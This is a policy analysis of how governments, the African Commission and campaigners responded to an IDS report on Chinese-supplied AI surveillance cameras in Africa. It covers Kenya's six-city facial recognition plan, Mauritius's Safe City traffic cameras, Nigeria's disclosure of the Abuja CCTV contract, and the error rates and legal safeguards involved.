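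Facial recognition errors would affect some people more than others. A man who looks like a wanted robber might set off an alert every morning on his way to work, and compensation for one stop would not prevent the next. The police could store his face template with a note that he is the wrong man, but this would put an innocent person in a police database because of the software's mistake, so he should be able to choose whether they do it. If the software makes more mistakes with darker skin, as Roberts warned, error rates from tests on mostly white faces could be much too low for Lagos or Kampala.

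Redress therefore cannot depend on people coming forward. Officers should give everyone they stop a note with the time, the reason and the address for complaints, and the software should record whether each alert was right. The overseer could then publish the error rate and order a stricter matching threshold if the rate was too high. If a stricter threshold reduced false alerts to one in every 100,000 scans of innocent people, there would be about 10 a day instead of 1,000, which would spare far more people than a complaints office could compensate. The software might then find only 70 of the 100 wanted people, but seven of every eight alerts would be correct.

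## How governments and regional bodies responded

Most of these safeguards depend on the government that runs the cameras. By early December 2026, almost nine months after the IDS report came out, no public reply from any government or official document using the report's findings had come to light. Several governments bought, extended or disclosed camera systems in those months, but nothing links their decisions to the report. The dates alone prove little, since a loan, tender or bill often takes longer than that to prepare.

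### Why the silence proves little

Searches for responses to the report covered the report in general, the Chinese government, the suppliers and Nigeria, along with surveillance news from Kenya and Mauritius. They did not cover official statements from the other eight countries, the African Union's political bodies, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), the East African Community or the Southern African Development Community (SADC). A minister in Uganda or Senegal, for example, may have responded to local journalists without being noticed abroad.

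Even if a government was confirmed not to have responded, that would be weak evidence that it had rejected the advice. Governments have no duty to answer a research institute, and they often don't answer bodies with a better claim to a reply. For example, the African Commission's special rapporteur on freedom of expression writes to governments about reported abuses and asks them to explain. *Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa* (Topsy-Sonoo, 2026) lists 15 such letters from December 2025 to May 2026. Eight went to countries in the IDS report: three to Uganda, two each to Algeria and Egypt, and one to Zambia. The list records written replies to three of the eight, although Zambia's letter was only days old when the Commission's session ended.

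Algeria gave little detail when it answered one letter about the detention of a news site director and another journalist. It stated that the case had nothing to do with journalism and rested on "specific facts". None of the 15 letters was about cameras.

Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision know which functions they installed and whether their engineers can still connect to the control rooms, but they have not said. Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa with ZTE, Hikvision and Huawei* presents both the argument that the systems can counter terrorism and curb crime and critics' fears of repression. A company that wanted to defend its product could go beyond that argument and publish test results from one city.

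### Kenya's plan for six cities

Kenya has come closest to acting against the report's advice. In June 2026 the interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, announced in a television interview that the government would bring facial recognition to six major cities, starting with Nairobi. Kamau (2026), in *Nairobi to Get Facial Recognition Cameras First*, puts the cost of the police identification project at KSh 25 billion (about $190 million), close to the $219 million the IDS report gives for Kenya's earlier systems.

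According to Biometric Update, the report recommends that governments pass a specific law "first". Kenya still has no statute on facial recognition in public places, and Ngugi (2026), in *Big Brother is Watching as Kenya Joins the CCTV Surveillance Club*, raised questions about oversight and data protection as soon as the country's CCTV plan became known. Parliament could still pass a law before the cameras start identifying people, but the plan would go against the report's advice if the police began using the system without one.

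The most consequential part of the plan is a connection to the database of the National Registration Bureau, which issues identity cards. At the error rate used in the earlier examples, searching such a database would produce too many false matches to identify everyone in a crowd. But if the software made only one false match per billion comparisons and the database held 30 million photographs, a march of 10,000 people would produce about 300 false matches and perhaps close to 10,000 correct ones. Better software would spare many people a wrongful stop, but a Kenyan law would have to regulate more than error rates because the police could also use that software to draw up a nearly complete list of the marchers.

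The law could allow a narrower connection, in which detectives submit one suspect's picture with a judge's approval and the system blocks searches of whole crowds. Without such a rule, opponents could reasonably challenge the connection in court. Kenyans gave their photographs to get an identity card, and the data protection act's limit on reusing data for a new purpose may apply to the police despite their security exemption. Kenya's constitution also lets people sue over a threatened violation of their rights, so a claimant could sue before the police had tracked anyone.

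### Other decisions in Kenya

In July 2026 the Kenyan government published its first national AI policy and asked for the public's views. Ogada (2026), in *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data*, describes plans to invest in local data centres and cloud services so that the country depends less on foreign-owned systems. AI platform providers would have to ensure that Kenyan law governs data generated in Kenya.

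This resembles the IDS report's recommendation on data sovereignty, though nothing suggests that the ministry took the idea from the report. The policy would do little about police cameras. It requires organisations that deploy AI to comply with the Data Protection Act, which leaves the police almost free to decide how long they keep footage. Moving the footage to a server in Nairobi would not change that. Parliament would also have to pass legislation before the policy could bind the police as a camera law would.

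Asked whether Kenya had enough control over data held by foreign companies, the country's outgoing Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, answered, "It's a yes and no." According to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026), Kassait counted a government cloud policy as progress but said that reliance on foreign technology and a shortage of local expertise weakened Kenya in negotiations. Kassait was speaking about multinational companies in general, but the remarks are still useful official support for Wakabi's argument about dependence on vendors, because a data commissioner has no obvious reason to make the government look weak.

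The timing of Kassait's departure matters for the six-city plan because the next commissioner could either ask for a data protection assessment before Nairobi's cameras start work or leave the matter to the interior ministry.

A High Court ruling in November 2026 may also make redress harder in Kenya. The regulator had awarded KSh 1.25 million, a little under $10,000, over CCTV at Nutrihealth, a private clinic. The court set the award aside because the clinic had not had a hearing, but left the regulator's order about the camera in place. Rijo (2026), in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*, reports that the judge also found that the Data Protection Act does not expressly empower the regulator to decide damages. The complaint goes back to the regulator in January 2027.

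The case did not involve police cameras, and another judge might read the act differently. But the act provides for compensation, and complaining to the regulator is much cheaper than suing. If the regulator can order a camera's removal but can't award money, a person held overnight because of a false match might have to sue for compensation. Parliament could fix this with a one-sentence amendment.

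### Mauritius extends its cameras to drivers

In February 2025, 13 months before the IDS report came out, the newly elected Prime Minister of Mauritius, Navin Ramgoolam, told parliament that he had halted a mass surveillance system, which he alleged the previous government had operated. International IDEA's *Prime Minister halts mass surveillance system allegedly operated by previous government* (2025) explains that concern had grown after someone leaked recordings of phone conversations involving politicians, journalists and diplomats. The decision did not end the Safe City project.

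Ramgoolam's government is now finding new uses for the Safe City cameras. Le Mauricien's *Sévir contre les infractions grâce aux caméras Safe City* reports that in July 2026 the transport minister, Osman Mahomed, discussed the plans with the police, the Prime Minister's Office and the road safety unit. The cameras would first detect speeding and drivers using their phones, and could later detect other offences. As an opposition MP in 2018, Mahomed had struggled to get the project's loan terms explained in parliament.

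Traffic enforcement is a less worrying use than watching the opposition, and it may save lives. The government's design determines whether it also creates a record of everyone's movements. For example, if two cameras stand 2 kilometres apart on a road with an 80 km/h limit, a driver who obeys the limit takes at least 90 seconds to travel between them. The software could delete the plates of cars that take at least that long and keep only those of speeding cars. Phone detection is more intrusive because the cameras have to photograph the inside of the car, and the software could mistake an empty hand near an ear for one holding a phone.

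Le Mauricien's account mentions no rules on storing or sharing this data. The planned amendments to the Road Traffic Act would change who manages traffic by turning the road safety unit into a national lead agency. In an interview with Le Défi Media Group, the lawyer Assadullah Durbarry argued that the 2017 Data Protection Act no longer fully fits systems that analyse behaviour and contribute to automated decisions, and that a person should make the final decision. He also recalled that the government had talked of modernising data protection to bring it closer to European rules. A new act could protect privacy much more than rules for traffic cameras would if it also removed the Prime Minister's power to exempt police data.

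The government will have an early chance to show whether it buys systems more openly than its predecessor did. Dev Sunassy, who complained to the Financial Crimes Commission about the renewal of the software and server contract, said a whistleblower gave him his information. According to Le Mauricien's *Dev Sunassy dénonce le renouvellement d’un contrat*, he also called on Ramgoolam to find out how the contract came to be renewed. Publishing both bids and the reasons for the choice would answer him and go further than anything the government published before the original purchase.

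### Nigeria discloses an old contract

In May 2026 Nigeria's finance ministry released details of a large camera project in the capital, Abuja. It did so under pressure from a Nigerian campaign group, the Socio-Economic Rights and Accountability Project (SERAP), rather than in response to the report's recommendation on open procurement.

The Federal High Court had ordered the ministry on 15 May 2023 to disclose the payments, the contractors and the state of the project. SERAP began contempt proceedings when the ministry did not comply. News Central TV's *SERAP Asks Government to Expose Abuja CCTV Contractors* dates SERAP's notice to January 2026, two months before the IDS report came out. The Guardian Nigeria's *SERAP demands disclosure of contractors in $460m Abuja CCTV project* dates the ministry's letter to 15 May 2026, three years after the court's order.

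The disclosed figures also cast doubt on what the IDS report's total for Nigeria covers. Nigeria Housing Market's *Federal Government Faces Transparency Questions Over $460m Abuja CCTV Contract* reports that Nigeria received about $399.5 million from China Eximbank between 2011 and 2013 and added about $70.5 million of its own, with ZTE as the main contractor. The two sums add up to $470 million, the figure the IDS report gives for Nigeria, so the article and the IDS report probably describe the same purchase.

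If they do, the $470 million is the cost of one project, although the launch text described it as what Nigeria has spent "to date". Nigeria drew the loan for that project more than a decade ago, and any later purchases would add to the total. Much of today's facial recognition software did not exist in 2013, so unless Nigeria has upgraded the system since, part of what the report counts as AI surveillance may be ordinary CCTV.

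The disclosure also shows that the supplier delivered 61,970 of 68,005 units of equipment, leaving 6,035, or about 9%, unaccounted for. SERAP says the government has not explained whether it paid for the missing units, and it questions whether the system ever became fully operational. The ministry says local subcontractors "may have been engaged", but it has no detailed records of which Nigerian companies received money from the loan.

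The missing records show a gap in the proposal for open procurement. A law requiring ministries to publish contracts achieves little if nobody kept the subcontracts. The law should also require ministries to record every payment down to the last subcontractor, and preferably make the next loan instalment depend on their doing so. SERAP considers the ministry's answer partial compliance and has threatened to continue the contempt case.

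### Guinea and Zambia

Guinea, which is not one of the 11 countries, signed its $56 million surveillance deal a day after the report came out, so the negotiators can hardly have had time to read it. According to ADF Magazine, the transitional council signed the deal. The council was serving as an interim parliament and may have approved a contract that ministers had negotiated earlier. The deal is therefore not evidence that Guinea ignored the report's advice.

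Zambia's cancellation of RightsCon, a large international meeting on human rights and technology, is harder to interpret. The meeting was due to take place in Lusaka from 5 to 8 May, but the government first postponed it and then cancelled it. According to Topsy-Sonoo, the government said it needed full information about the planned topics to check that they matched Zambia's values and policy priorities. Topsy-Sonoo protested in a letter that the cancellation shrank civic space and sent the wrong signal in an election year.

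There is no evidence that Zambia cancelled the conference because of the IDS report, which would have been one of many subjects there. But researchers lost a chance to discuss the cameras with officials in a country that owns them. The cancellation also makes the government look less willing to debate surveillance in public, which is more troubling than its failure to answer the report.

### What the African Commission did

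Most of what the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights did on digital rights in 2026 either predated the report or concerned other technology. The table lists the relevant actions in date order.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Legal force | Connection with street cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Resolution 655 on elections | Recommendation to states | The Commission adopted it three days before the report came out. |
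| 15 April | Call for comments on draft guidelines on access to data | None until adoption, then non-binding guidance | The guidelines could support requests for contracts and statistics. |
| 24 April to 20 May | Special rapporteur's report to the 87th session | Account of activities, with recommendations | It does not mention cameras. |
| 20 May | Resolution on human rights defenders | Recommendation to states | It expresses concern about growing surveillance. |
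| Contributions due by 10 September | Anti-torture committee's call for papers | None | It names facial recognition in public spaces. |

The special rapporteur's report does not cite the IDS report, and published accounts of the May resolution and the call for papers don't mention a citation either.

The Commission's new work in 2026 was on guidelines for putting three earlier resolutions into practice. Resolutions 620, 630 and 631 deal with access to data, false information online and public-interest content on platforms. Topsy-Sonoo dates the first to the Commission's session of October and November 2024 and the other two to 2025. Development Diaries' *As Africa Adopts New Digital Rights Resolutions, Here Are Four Crucial Questions* reported that the Commission adopted three major resolutions on World Press Freedom Day, 3 May 2026, but these are evidently the same three.

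The draft guidelines on access to data may be the most useful of these for the IDS recommendations. Topsy-Sonoo lists "maximum disclosure" of public data and of relevant private data among the guidelines' principles. A journalist could cite this when asking for the price of a camera contract or the monthly number of face searches, and a company that runs the system for the police might have to answer too. Comments closed on 14 July, but the Commission can still change the text before adopting it. Naming surveillance contracts in the text would make the guidelines much harder for a police force to ignore.

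The May resolution on human rights defenders deals with surveillance more directly. Media Rights Agenda's *African Commission Condemns Growing Attacks on Human Rights Defenders Across Africa* reports that the Commission listed increased surveillance, democratic backsliding and repression across borders as major threats to activists, and said the threats often intensify around elections. The Commission asked states to review their national security and counter-terrorism laws and insisted that limits on freedoms meet the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and accountability. This is essentially the test Wakabi applied to the cameras. Campaigners could use the request to argue for narrower security exemptions in data protection acts, although governments are free to ignore it.

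### Facial recognition as a torture issue

The African Commission's Committee for the Prevention of Torture in Africa came closest to the subject of the IDS report. It chose "Torture and Digital Surveillance in Africa" as the theme of its 2026 newsletter and invited papers from researchers, journalists and rights groups. Media Rights Agenda's *African Countries Using Digital Technologies to Repress Journalists, Others, Says ACHPR Committee* reports the committee's view that governments can use digital technology to identify and locate critics, who then face a greater risk of secret detention and torture. The committee also raised the possibility that permanent surveillance could itself be psychological pressure that violates Article 5 of the African Charter, which protects dignity and prohibits torture.

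This could matter legally because the Charter contains no express right to privacy. The ban on torture is also absolute, so a government could not defend a violation by arguing that the cameras reduce robbery. But a claimant would have to show severe suffering, and being filmed on the way to work would fall far short of that. The argument is much stronger when police use a camera to find someone and then beat them. The beating already violates Article 5, and the camera matters mainly for deciding who else was responsible.

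The committee's chairperson, Hatem Essaïem, asked for particular attention to private companies that supply surveillance technology to states, "often outside any accountability framework". The committee had worked with the Omega Research Foundation on the trade in shackles and electric shock devices, and it now wants to know whether similar controls could cover spyware, facial recognition and data collection platforms. This overlaps with Wakabi's proposal for export controls.

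The comparison with torture equipment has limits. A state can ban the sale of electric shock belts because they have few uses compatible with human rights, but camera systems have many lawful uses, and the harm depends on what the buyer does later. Licences with conditions would therefore suit cameras better than a ban. A licence could, for example, forbid the buyer from linking the cameras to an identity register without a judge's approval. The exporter would also need a way to check whether the buyer had complied.

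The Commission published a draft of its AI study in April 2025, almost a year before the IDS report, but it is unclear whether it has adopted a final version. Topsy-Sonoo's account of work up to May 2026 does not mention the study. If the text can still be changed, the Commission could add a chapter on privacy, which the draft lacks, and address street cameras there.

The special rapporteur could act sooner by sending Kenya a letter, which needs no new resolution. The letter could ask which law will govern the six-city system and who assessed its effects on human rights. Kenya might not reply, but the Commission would have asked officially, and its next report would record whether Kenya answered.

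### How campaigners, lawyers and journalists used the findings

The report had more influence outside government. In April 2026 CMS published a briefing on the findings that cited coverage in The Guardian. The briefing may bring the findings to companies that would not otherwise read a human rights report. The other main users were people who already campaigned on surveillance. In his interview with CIVICUS, Wakabi urged civil society groups to keep documenting abuses and to offer digital security training and legal help to those affected.

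His organisation, CIPESA, returned to the subject in June with a statement opposing "opaque infrastructure deals" and data-sharing arrangements. AllAfrica republished the statement in *Civic Space in Africa Is Not Only Constrained By Arrests, Vague Laws* (2026). CIPESA also launched its annual study of internet freedom at a four-day forum, according to its *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2026 Report Launched at FIFAfrica26* (2026). These activities keep attention on the issue, but they do not show that the findings have persuaded anyone new, since Wakabi co-edited the Institute of Development Studies report.

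Some findings were stated more strongly when others repeated them. According to the May essay in Global Voices, the IDS mapping shows cameras clustered where opposition parties organise and "not where ordinary crime is highest". In his interview a month earlier, Wakabi had made the point about opposition areas only for Mozambique, and had qualified it with "reportedly". The essay also describes software that flags likely protest organisers before anything has happened, but it names no African city where police use it.

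A government that does eventually reply will probably answer the weakest claim. If Senegal's interior ministry, for example, showed that its cameras monitor traffic and crime, it could dismiss the whole report without discussing the country's lack of a camera law. Campaigners would do better to lead with facts that a ministry can't easily dispute, such as a contract awarded without a tender or a surveillance system that no law covers. SERAP took that approach in Nigeria and obtained the loan figures, the contractor's name and an equipment count.
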